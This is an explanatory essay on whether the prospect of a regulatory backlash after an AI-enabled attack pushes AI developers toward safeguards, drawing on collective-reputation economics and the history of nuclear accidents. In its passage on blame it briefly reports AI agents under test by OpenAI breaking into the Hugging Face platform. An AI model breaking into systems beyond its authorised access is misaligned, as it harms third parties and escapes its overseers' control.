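# Regulatory backlash after an AI-enabled attack as a cost to AI developers

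## The claim that developers would pay for an attack through regulation

A regulatory backlash is a set of new legal restrictions that governments place on an industry because an event has angered the public or politicians. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have reason to think about such a backlash because their most capable models can write software, find security holes and answer expert questions in biology, and people who want to do harm can ask for the same help. A misuse catastrophe is an attack that uses AI and kills a great many people or causes wide disruption, for example by releasing a pathogen or cutting off a region's electricity.

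Most of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the company whose model the attackers used, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm that they do not bear. Courts can shift some of the cost back to the developer by awarding damages. But victims would have to show that the model made a difference and that the developer should be liable along with the attacker, and the developer could not pay out more than it owns. Insurance may not cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

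According to the argument from backlash, a developer has a selfish reason to prevent an attack if it expects governments to respond by halting AI development or requiring companies to get permission for every new model. It would then stand to lose money whether or not a court found it at fault.

Anthropic has given investors a similar warning. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "even if our own models do not cause such harm," a significant incident involving any frontier AI (the most capable general models) could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business." This is good evidence that Anthropic finds the mechanism plausible. It is weaker evidence of anything more, because a company selling shares has reason to list every hazard it can think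 of, and Anthropic used 93 of the document's 335 pages to do so. The warning also doesn't show that the company spends more on safeguards as a result.

### What a backlash would cost

A backlash could take the form of a moratorium, licensing requirements, or a loss of public acceptance, which businesses call social license. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute. A moratorium or licensing requirements would go well beyond these laws.

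A moratorium is a legal halt, temporary or open-ended, to developing or using a technology. A developer would lose sales during one but still have to pay many of its bills. Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the figure nearer $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Mills reported that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that a missed obligation could trigger other defaults and force the company to repay debt early. A long enough moratorium could therefore ruin even a profitable developer.

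How much a shorter halt would hurt developers depends on what it covers. A ban on using models would end revenue at once, but a ban only on training new ones would leave existing models on sale. It would also spare each developer the expense of building a successor while its rivals are barred from building theirs, so a company in the lead might benefit.

Licensing requires a firm to get official permission before it builds or releases a product. It delays releases, which hurts in a market where a new model can lose its lead within months, and firms must pay for testers, auditors and tighter security to comply. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for much of this in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He modeled his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers (cyberattack,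 biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a release that presented unacceptable risks.

The proposal may be sincere, or it may be shrewd, because fixed compliance costs burden a rich company less than a small rival. Either way, a developer that lobbies for licensing cannot be very afraid of licensing itself, though it might fear a version that legislators write in anger. Amodei wanted the power to block releases to cover only the four dangers, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Legislators in a hurry would probably leave out those limits.

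Social license is the public acceptance, separate from legal permission, that an industry needs to operate and grow. An industry can lose it without any change in national law, as when customers go elsewhere or towns refuse building permits. AI developers already face some local resistance because the data centers that house their computers have become unpopular. Fortune (2026) cited polls in which 71 percent or more of Americans opposed a data center in their area, a higher level of opposition than for nuclear plants. Ortutay reported that Anthropic listed this opposition among its risks, along with the danger that a company short of computing power cannot train competitive models.

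Government hostility can also reduce a developer's sales. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has since warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, according to Nolan. The dispute involved only one company and no attack, but it suggests how a government's hostility can deter private buyers.

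Any of these prospects would also raise developers' cost of capital, since investors and lenders want a higher return from a business that a legislature might close. A failure by an AI agent could hurt shareholders even without a court case. Rolfes, interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, listed tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and damaged trust among business customers as possible consequences, alongside legal liability.

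### The links that must hold

For the threat of backlash to make a developer more careful, all of the following must be true:

1. An attack occurs, or has a real chance of occurring.
2. People come to believe that AI contributed to it.
3. Their anger turns against AI development, and not only against the attackers or the officials who failed to stop them.
4. Governments adopt a binding rule. (A loss of social license can do damage without one.)
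5. The rule costs this particular developer money.
6. The developer expects all this at the time when it decides how careful to be.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after an attack, blame, anger, a binding rule and a cost to the developer each follow from the step before with a probability of 70 percent. The developer then pays in about 24 percent of cases. If the rule would cost it $100 billion, the expected cost of an attack is $24 billion. But a safeguard's value to the developer depends on how far it lowers the chance of an attack, and one that cuts the yearly chance by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $24 million a year. It is worth less if attackers can switch to a competitor's model or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because its trained parameters are public, and which its developer cannot withdraw. The backlash might still hit every developer,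 whichever model the attackers used, so much of the argument depends on the economics of that shared loss.

Blame for an AI-enabled attack can be hard to establish. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private machine would leave the developer no record. People who know whether AI was used may also decline to say. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* reports that the US military refused to say whether it had used AI in planning an American strike that killed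 more than 160 people at an Iranian elementary school. But a backlash depends on what people believe, and they may conclude that AI was the cause well before an investigator does.

Anger against AI development seems the easiest part of the claim to accept, because it was already evident without a misuse catastrophe. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Within two days, senators and representatives of both parties were calling for guardrails or describing the danger in stark terms, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence.

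It also weakens the argument. If strict rules are coming regardless, an attack harms developers only by making those rules harsher or bringing them sooner. The more hostile the politics become on their own, the smaller this added harm may be, and the less a developer gains by preventing the attack.

It is much less certain that anger would produce a binding rule. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause that same week, arguing that China would not join one. A government that holds this view might respond to an attack with arrests, sanctions and new security requirements but leave AI development alone. The objection is weaker against licensing than against a moratorium, since licensing would slow a country's developers without stopping them.

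The claim also depends on the developer's own judgment. Mills reported that Anthropic concedes that its success depends on having the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than the safety measures to match. Delaying a release almost certainly costs money this quarter, while a backlash might come later and might be caused by someone else's carelessness. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies do appear to expect one. They are privately preparing for a political revolt after a large AI-driven cyberattack, according to Anadolu's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event*, but some of that preparation consists of trying to shape future legislation. A company can lower its expected losses by making an attack less likely or by making the response gentler, but a gentler response doesn't protect anyone else.

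### Chernobyl and the Hindenburg

People who warn of a backlash usually cite an older disaster. In March 2025, Egan and Salvador of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, wrote *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*. The article argued that a single large AI disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 had turned it against nuclear reactors. It cited an estimate that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. In the full text, which Just Security published, Egan and Salvador wrote that such an incident could "shatter the social license for AI innovation" and build support for overly burdensome rules.

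Egan and Salvador, though, addressed their advice to the US government. They wanted it to keep its AI testing experts, set up a central system for reporting incidents and agree on response plans with industry in advance. They judged that private action alone would probably not manage the risks. In this best-known version of the Chernobyl comparison, they therefore treated backlash as a reason for public oversight and did not assume that fear of it would keep developers careful.

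Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, used the example of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. In a February 2026 interview with *The Guardian*, quoted by Tangermann, he said of the airship, "It was a dead technology from that point on," and called a similar moment "a real risk for AI." RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) gave two of his scenarios, a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. Wooldridge predicted that something of the kind will happen because companies are rushing to get products to market. If he is right, they are doing so despite the threat of ruin.

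Tangermann relayed a March 2026 report in *The Economist* that leaders of AI firms fear a Chernobyl-style event involving their technology.

It is unclear how well either comparison applies to AI. Travelers who gave up on airships could take an ocean liner or, before long, an airplane, and countries that gave up on reactors could burn coal and gas. Businesses and armies that have built their work around AI have no such ready substitute, so they would probably resist a ban. The cause of the nuclear backlash is also disputed. A 2026 commentary in Fortune attributed the backlash of the 1980s to the industry's failure to win public support. By that account, an AI developer could prevent every attack and still face a backlash if people never saw why they needed its product.

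### Accidents and attacks

Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Hindenburg were all accidents. A misuse catastrophe has an attacker in it, and that may change the response.

After a reactor meltdown, the public can blame only the people who designed, ran and regulated the reactor. After an AI-enabled attack, it can also blame the attackers, and governments can do things other than regulate developers, such as hunt down the group, punish a state that sheltered it, restrict the sale of dangerous pathogens and harden the power grid. An attack also doesn't show buyers that the product fails in ordinary use, as an accident does, because the attacker succeeds when the model works. A government under attack may even want more AI for its own defense. According to the report that Anadolu relayed, most cybersecurity professionals believe that only other AI systems can counter rogue AI, and a country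 that believed the same would be slow to shut down its own developers.

Other considerations point toward a harsher response. Attackers learn from one another, so the public would have more reason to fear a repeat than it would after an accident. The attackers may be dead, unknown or out of reach abroad, which would leave the developer as the easiest party to punish. The developer would also struggle to claim that it was surprised. Anthropic has told investors that it could suffer if "our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse," as quoted by Ortutay, and it has publicly described attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. Opponents would cite those warnings against it after a real attack.

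These differences between accidents and attacks do not settle which response is more likely, but they make a fall in reactor building after an accident uncertain evidence of what would follow an attack. The break-in at Hugging Face is uncertain evidence for the same reason. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, so the public had no outside attacker to blame, and the anger at developers may have been greater than it would be if a terrorist group had done the damage.

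## Models of how one developer's failure becomes a cost to all

An attack that uses one company's model costs other developers money only if customers, voters or officials treat AI developers as a group. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026) call the gains and losses that come from association with others "reputational externalities." An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Economists and management researchers have studied why people judge firms as a group and how this changes what a firm will spend on safety. Most of their cases come from older industries such as chemicals and oil, but much of the reasoning applies to AI.

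### Why outsiders judge firms together

Collective reputation is the standing that firms share when outsiders cannot or do not tell them apart. The economist Jean Tirole was, to his knowledge, the first to model it formally, in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), a working paper that became a journal article in 1996. He assumed that outsiders see only some of each group member's past conduct and use the group's record to fill the gaps. If they saw none of a member's conduct, that member would gain nothing by behaving well, and if they saw all of it, they could ignore the group's record.

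In Tirole's model, a customer decides whether to trust a supplier with valuable work or to offer less valuable work that a cheat could not damage as badly. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when it pays. Cheating brings an immediate gain, G. A supplier earns B from the valuable work and a smaller amount, b, from the other kind. In the simplest version, each later customer has a probability x of discovering that the supplier has cheated before. Where customers trust suppliers with clean records, an opportunist stays honest only if

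G < x × δ × (B − b)

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the supplier gives to the next period's earnings. Suppose trust is worth $10 million a period, customers discover past cheating half the time, and δ is 0.9. The opportunist will cheat for any gain above $4.5 million.

Where most suppliers cheat, customers distrust even those with clean records, because many cheats have not been caught. Suppliers then gain nothing from honesty, so opportunists cheat and the distrust is justified. Tirole found that one bad episode can tip a group from trust into permanent distrust. Suppliers who cheated during the episode keep cheating because their records are already bad. Customers who cannot tell newcomers from veterans suspect everyone, and if the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers gain nothing from honesty either. In the example Tirole worked through, a short crackdown does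 not restore trust.

For AI, this suggests that a backlash could weaken the incentive it is supposed to provide, because a developer that expects harsh treatment whatever it does has less reason to be careful. But the damage in the model is permanent only if customers cannot recognize newcomers, and regulators who deal with a handful of famous companies usually know which ones are new.

Tirole applied the model to corrupt officials and to workers within a firm. Management researchers extended the idea to whole industries. In 2002 Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that the firms in an industry share a "reputation commons," by analogy with a fishery or pasture that many people use and nobody owns. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King explained that a commons exists when one firm's actions change how people judge another. A firm that cuts corners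 keeps the savings but shares the damage to the industry's reputation with its rivals, so it will cut more corners than is best for the industry as a whole.

Firms can also share a penalty when nobody thinks badly of most of them. Barnett and King noted that regulators often find it easier to write one rule for an industry than to treat its members individually, and that a common rule leaves less room for corruption. Regulators may also not know which firms are responsible. The US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers to pay for the Superfund cleanup program. An AI licensing law would probably apply to every developer above some size, even if legislators knew whose model the attackers had used.

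A good record may not protect a firm from a backlash against its industry. Yue and Ingram's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* points out that Nike, Gap and Starbucks suffered in such backlashes despite offering better working conditions than their competitors. Activists may prefer to target responsible firms because they expect them to give in more easily.

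How much a good record helps depends on what outsiders can find out. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, distinguished between the ability to tell competitors apart and the ability to assess how well each performs. Most people who follow AI can tell OpenAI from Anthropic, but few can assess either company's safeguards. Lenox expected people in that position to single out particular firms on simplistic grounds. A famous developer could then suffer more than an obscure one that had been less careful.

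### The weakest firm

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not contribute to it. Fauchart and Cowan (2014), in *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, argued that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, one whose level for everyone is set by the smallest contribution. The usual illustration is a dike around a low island. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so a landowner gains nothing by building higher than the neighbor who builds lowest. The paper drew on the case of European chlorine companies, which worked together to restore their reputation after critics accused them of being unsafe.

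If reputation worked exactly like the dike, a firm would be only as careful as the least careful firm in its industry. But it would be willing to raise its standards if it were confident that the least careful firm would do the same. The problem would then be partly one of coordination, and more careful firms would have a reason to help the least careful one improve, even at their own expense.

Attackers can look for the least guarded AI model, so one developer's model can be the weak link. If four developers' models refuse to help someone make a pathogen and a fifth developer's model helps, all five companies may face the backlash. This applies only if the fifth model is capable enough to be useful. A developer with a clear lead in biology might be the weak link for biological attacks even if its safeguards were better than everyone else's, because attackers who needed that level of skill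 could not get it anywhere else.

### What a safeguard is worth to the firm that pays for it

Let L_i be the amount that a backlash would cost developer i. Suppose that a safeguard cuts the developer's chance of causing a backlash from p to p − d, and that other sources, independently, have a chance q of causing one anyway. Without the safeguard, the chance of avoiding a backlash is (1 − p) × (1 − q). With it, the chance is (1 − p + d) × (1 − q). The difference is d × (1 − q), so to the developer the safeguard is worth

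d × L_i × (1 − q)

The losses that the safeguard spares other developers do not appear in this formula, because the developer has no financial reason to count them.

Suppose a regulatory backlash would cost each of five developers $100 billion, and a $3 billion safeguard would cut one developer's chance of triggering it from 2 percent to 1 percent. If there is no other source of risk, the safeguard reduces that developer's expected loss by $1 billion and the five developers' combined expected loss by $5 billion. The industry as a whole would want the safeguard, but the developer would not spend $3 billion to save $1 billion. Its rivals face the same choice about their own safeguards, and each would like the others to pay. Economists call enjoying such a benefit without paying for it free riding.

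Now suppose that other sources have a 40 percent chance of causing the backlash anyway. The developer's saving falls to $0.6 billion, because the safeguard saves it nothing if another source causes the backlash. The industry's saving falls to $3 billion, which equals the cost of the safeguard. If the chance were any higher, the safeguard would cost more than it saved the industry as a whole.

A start-up with $5 billion at stake would save only $50 million if there were no other source of risk, although its model might be just as dangerous. A developer would need $300 billion at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself, or $500 billion if others had a 40 percent chance of causing the backlash. The largest companies may have that much to lose, given the size of Anthropic's computing commitments. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Lenders and suppliers would bear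 the rest, so shareholders may count much less than the full loss when they decide how much to spend on safeguards.

None of these sums include the harm to victims. If an attack would do $1 trillion of harm to people outside the industry, cutting its probability by one percentage point would save them $10 billion on average, ten times what it saves the developer. Courts could make up the developer's $2 billion shortfall, but only by making the developer pay $200 billion in damages for each attack.

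*Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) analyzes a similar problem with identical firms. Each firm can pay to eliminate its own risk of an accident, and every accident costs every firm in the industry. No firm pays when this shared loss is small compared with the net cost of precaution, which is the cost minus the damages a careful firm avoids. All firms pay when the shared loss is large. In some cases in between, some firms pay and others do not, even though they started out identical.

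That mixed outcome arises because Baniak and Grajzl assumed that each further accident costs the industry more than the last, as people condemn mistakes more quickly after living through a crisis. This assumption has some support from the US chemical industry, where Barnett and King found that accidents did more harm to other firms after a major crisis. Under it, careless rivals make a safeguard more valuable, which reverses one result of the worked example. Suppose that one attack would bring reporting rules that cost a developer $10 billion, and a second would bring a halt that raised its total loss to $100 billion. If nobody else will cause an attack, a safeguard that cuts the developer's own risk by one percentage point is worth $0.1 billion. If others have a 40 percent chance of causing one, the safeguard is worth $0.42 billion, because the developer's own failure might then be the one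 that brings the halt.

When rivals are careless, a developer gains less from its own care if it expects governments to halt the industry after the first attack, because a rival's attack may bring the halt anyway. It gains more from care if it expects governments to respond to the first attack with only a warning.

Baniak and Grajzl also found that a shared reputation can make up for weak liability law in some cases and lead firms away from the best outcome for society in others. Nothing guarantees that a backlash would be the right size. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) calculated the right size of a tax for a related problem, in which companies decide when to adopt a technology that may turn out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster strikes, some companies that have already adopted the technology will be unable to give it up. Each company counts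 only its own share of the damage, so it adopts the technology too early. A tax before the disaster would correct this if it equaled the expected difference between the damage to society and the damage to the company.

Fear of a backlash works somewhat like this tax, since it adds to what a company could lose. But legislators reacting to an attack would have no particular reason to match the penalty to that gap. The comparison is also limited because Acemoglu and Lensman treated the timing of the disaster as independent of how many companies adopt the technology. Companies in their model can reduce the damage by waiting, but cannot make the disaster less likely.

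Acemoglu and Lensman set aside taxes imposed after a disaster, partly because the threat of them may not be credible. By then, companies that could stop using the technology would already have done so, and a tax would not change what the others did. A government that considered only the tax's effect on behavior might therefore not impose one. An angry government might impose it anyway, so a backlash may be a more credible threat than a planned penalty.

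### When the backlash does not hit everyone equally

In the example, all five developers lose the same amount whoever is at fault. If regulators instead punished only the developer whose model the attackers used, other companies' failures would cost a developer nothing, so its saving would be $1 billion however careless they were. Its rivals would lose nothing from its mistakes and might gain its customers.

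But investigators would have to trace the attack to the right company. If they could do so only half the time, the safeguard would save the developer $0.5 billion. It saves $0.6 billion when everyone is punished and other developers have a 40 percent chance of causing the backlash. Collective punishment only requires people to believe that AI was involved, and it can give a developer a stronger incentive when attacks are hard to trace and other developers are fairly careful.

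A licensing rule that spared careful firms would change the calculation far more. Suppose the rule would cost a developer $100 billion without the safeguard but only $20 billion with it. If other sources have a 40 percent chance of causing the backlash, the developer's expected loss is $41.2 billion without the safeguard and about $8.1 billion with it. Spending $3 billion on the safeguard would therefore reduce the expected loss by about $33 billion. Nearly all of that reduction comes from being prepared for a backlash that somebody else causes, so the carelessness of rivals gives the developer more reason to adopt the safeguard.

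This version of the argument is the most likely to change what a company does, but it depends on the developer expecting angry legislators to recognize good safeguards. Lenox thought firms would find it very hard to prove their own good conduct, because outsiders struggle to use one company's data without comparable data from its competitors. The incentive also applies only to the safeguards that a future license would require, so a developer might adopt those and neglect others that would do more to stop an attack.

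Some developers might gain from a backlash. A cap on model capability could favor laggards by letting them catch up while the leaders could not advance, just as a ban on training could favor the leaders. If a laggard would gain $10 billion from the cap, its L_i is minus $10 billion, and fear of the cap gives it no reason to pay for safeguards. It would still have to worry about lawsuits and damage to its own reputation.

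Licensing can also protect established companies from new competitors. *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (Maloney and McCormick, 1982) argued that environmental rules can make producers richer while reducing pollution, because the rules restrict access to a resource that anyone could previously use. An AI license could have a similar effect if it took years and a large legal staff to obtain. If the license cost an established developer $20 billion in testing and delays but kept out competitors that would have taken $25 billion of its profits, the developer would gain $5 billion. The losses would fall on the companies kept out, many of which might not exist before the attack and so could do nothing to prevent it.

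A national rule may not cover some developers. A foreign company might lose little under American licensing and gain customers from American developers. Open-weight models would stay in circulation, though a government could still punish the companies that released them. Developers the rule doesn't cover add to the risk of a backlash but have little reason to prevent one.

Developers that the rule covers would lose more in a backlash if their customers could switch to other models, but their safeguards would also achieve less if attackers could switch too. Suppose other models raise a developer's loss from $100 billion to $150 billion, but half the attacks its safeguard blocks succeed with another model and cause the backlash anyway. With no other source of risk, the safeguard is worth $0.75 billion to the developer, down from $1 billion.

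### Restraint under the threat of regulation

The threat of regulation can also influence firms before anything goes wrong. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argued that because people must spend time and money organizing to get new rules, firms can head off a law by voluntarily restraining themselves enough that its remaining benefit is not worth the effort. They tested this with data on toxic chemical releases, using growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms responded by cutting their releases.

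This is evidence that the prospect of regulation can make companies more careful, but chemical releases are much easier to observe than the risk of a catastrophe. Activists can compare one year's pollution with the next. A developer that cuts its chance of enabling an attack from 2 percent to 1 percent will probably have no such clear evidence of the improvement. If it wants to keep legislators away, it may do better to spend the money on visible restraint, such as published policies and test results. That restraint might also stop deterring legislation after an attack, because public anger would make it much easier to organize support for regulation where doing so had previously been too difficult.

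Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled agreements that polluters make with a regulator because they might otherwise face legislation. A company facing a 20 percent chance of a law that would cost it $10 billion should be willing to spend up to $2 billion on an agreement that removes the threat. If the chance is only 2 percent, it should spend no more than $200 million, so a weaker threat produces a weaker agreement. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that governments may turn to voluntary programs when political opposition blocks stronger measures. A voluntary commitment by an AI developer is therefore poor evidence that the developer fears a law.

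When several companies could together prevent a regulation, each would prefer that the others do the work. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that could avoid an emissions tax by meeting a joint target. They found that some firms still had an incentive to take part, although others could free-ride. For example, suppose that legislators will drop a rule costing each of five developers $10 billion if at least three of them adopt a $3 billion safeguard. If exactly three adopt it, any one of them would trigger the rule by quitting, so each pays $3 billion to avoid losing $10 billion. The other two pay nothing. The arrangement can also fail to start, because a developer that adopts the safeguard alone pays $3 billion and still faces the rule.

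Free riding is harder to overcome when the threat is a backlash after an attack. No number of careful developers eliminates the danger, and no developer can be sure that its own withdrawal would bring on the backlash, only that its safeguard changes the odds by perhaps a percentage point. Legislators could create a threshold by promising to hold off on new regulation if a certain number of developers passed an agreed test, but developers would have to believe that the promise would survive an attack. Developers could also try to hold one another to a standard, although Lenox noted that antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing a firm that breaks one.

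## Nuclear power after three accidents

People who expect a backlash against AI often cite nuclear power because the whole industry seems to have suffered for the failures of a few operators. After Three Mile Island in 1979, US regulators stopped licensing new plants for about a year and tightened the rules for all plants. After Chernobyl in 1986, Italy gave up nuclear power. After Fukushima in 2011, Germany decided to do the same, and every reactor in Japan went idle. Reactor construction also slumped in much of the world, though researchers disagree about how much of this the accidents caused.

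### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation got out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the 2 million people in the area at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

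The next day an environmental group petitioned the NRC to suspend the operating license of every pressurized water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, according to Denton's *Suspension of All Operating Licenses* (1979). The NRC took the much milder step of pausing new operating licenses, according to its own history, and from February 1980 it again let plants awaiting them load fuel and run low-power tests. It issued a full-power license that August, 17 months after the accident, and more than 40 others over the next nine years. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had been shut down for refueling during the accident, did not get permission to restart until 1985.

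The new safety rules lasted much longer than the pause. Utilities had to retrain their operators, upgrade piping, valves and fire protection, and accept at least two resident inspectors at every site. The industry also set up its own body to police safety. Ahearne (1989), in *Regulatory Impact of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Accident*, wrote that engineers on both sides had settled problems in a comfortable relationship until the accident changed it.

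One rule turned out to give opponents a veto. It required each utility to work with state and local authorities on a plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles, but the NRC could not force those authorities to cooperate. New York State refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to operate it. Massachusetts also refused to take part in planning for Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC got around the refusal by assuming that officials would help in a real emergency, and it licensed the plant. Seabrook's owners applied for a construction permit in 1973 but could not run the plant at full power until 1990, by which time it had cost more than $6 billion.

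In a backlash, a formal moratorium might therefore cost an AI developer far less than a reasonable-sounding rule that requires the consent of someone who wants the product gone.

Even these rules have not been permanent. A Republican Congress targeted them in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. SAN's 2026 article *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* reports that a critic named Lyman objected to plans to let some companies build reactors without thick containment structures. Lyman also said the NRC was considering exemptions from off-site emergency planning.

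### Chernobyl and Fukushima

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986, during a test for which operators had switched off safety systems. It had no containment building, and the wind spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in the first weeks and later resettled another 200,000.

*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) describes how differently European governments responded. Italy held a referendum in 1987 and then shut all four of its nuclear plants. Sweden had held its referendum earlier, after Three Mile Island, and had decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010. But the Swedish government still let utilities fuel new plants and build others, and it did not speed up the phase-out after Chernobyl, despite great public pressure. About two-thirds of the plants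 were still running at the end of 2010. A deadline thirty years away can satisfy angry voters, and it costs the industry much less than immediate closure.

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 meters high struck a power station at Fukushima whose defenses were designed for 5.7 meters. It washed away the diesel generators that ran the cooling pumps, and three reactors melted at least partially. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. No law ordered all of them to close, but as each one stopped for routine inspection, its owner could not get approval to start it again. By May 2012 every reactor was off. Two later ran for about a year, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015, when the first reactor restarted under a new regulator's stricter standards. Utilities had restarted 14 by the end of 2025. Tepco, the company that owned the Fukushima plant, restarted its first in January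 2026, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The shutdown affected every nuclear utility in the country, including those with no connection to Fukushima, and most of the reactors from before the accident have not restarted.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors almost immediately and passed a law that summer to close the other nine by 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until 2023. Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026) attributes the exit to decades of protest and to plans that governments of several parties had drawn up over twenty years. An earlier government had decided on a phase-out in 2000, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives months before Fukushima. The accident therefore led Germany to return to a policy it had recently abandoned, which would be easier than adopting a new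 one.

Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the utilities deserved compensation for part of their losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion. An AI developer that expected similar treatment would have less reason to fear a shutdown, but it would probably get no compensation for a rule that only made releasing its product slower or more expensive.

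### How much of the decline the accidents caused

Utilities were abandoning reactors well before the accident at Three Mile Island, which is popularly blamed for the decline of US nuclear power. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, describe causes other than the accident. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, and utilities ordered reactors assuming this growth would continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3 percent. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need to meet peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41 percent more. Costs were already climbing because builders had often started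 work with as little as a tenth of the design complete. Interest rates then peaked at about 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. At that rate, $1 billion of debt grows to about $2.5 billion in five years, and a half-built plant earns nothing to pay it down. Utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978 and eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

All this makes it unlikely that the industry would have flourished without the accident, but the accident may still have done substantial harm. Most of the cancellations came afterward, and Koomey and Hultman accepted that the new rules raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction. They also doubted that anyone would ever know exactly how much each cause contributed. The dates alone can't separate the causes, because interest rates peaked just as the new rules arrived.

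Opposition may also be partly responsible for the cost. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compared American states and found that those with more environmentalist politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. If protesters and sympathetic officials made reactors expensive, cost and backlash are not really competing explanations. But Koomey and Hultman noted that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, none of which had an accident like Three Mile Island.

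Comparing countries can help, because a cause peculiar to the United States should not affect reactor construction elsewhere. Csereklyei used data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 to estimate how much reactor capacity each country would have started building in a given year, based on its energy use and on what it had started the year before. She then looked for a shortfall after each accident. Chernobyl had a large and statistically significant negative effect worldwide. For Three Mile Island, she found a strong negative effect in the United States that lasted until the end of the data, and an effect close to zero in other countries.

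This casts doubt on the 72 percent fall in worldwide construction that Egan and Salvador linked to Three Mile Island. According to Csereklyei, construction starts had already fallen sharply from 1977, so anyone who simply compared the years before and after the accident would attribute an earlier decline to it. However, she reported that Fuhrmann had found in 2012 that both accidents had significant effects, using a model of whether countries built reactors at all.

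Csereklyei's method also has weaknesses. She did not know how long each accident's effect should last, so she tried every combination of durations, 30,504 for each country, and kept the one that best fit the data. This probably makes the effects look more certain than they are. Some results were absurd, as she acknowledged. For example, a minor Swiss reactor accident in 1969 appeared to hold back construction in China for decades. She interpreted her main estimate to mean that annual construction would have been 82 percent higher without Chernobyl, but a percentage increase means little for the observations in which a country started no reactors, which were at least half of the total.

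She also tested interest rates and inflation and found no significant effect. This is weak evidence against Koomey and Hultman, because US construction starts fell to zero around 1979 and stayed there, and it is hard to separate the effects of several things that changed at about the same time using data from one country.

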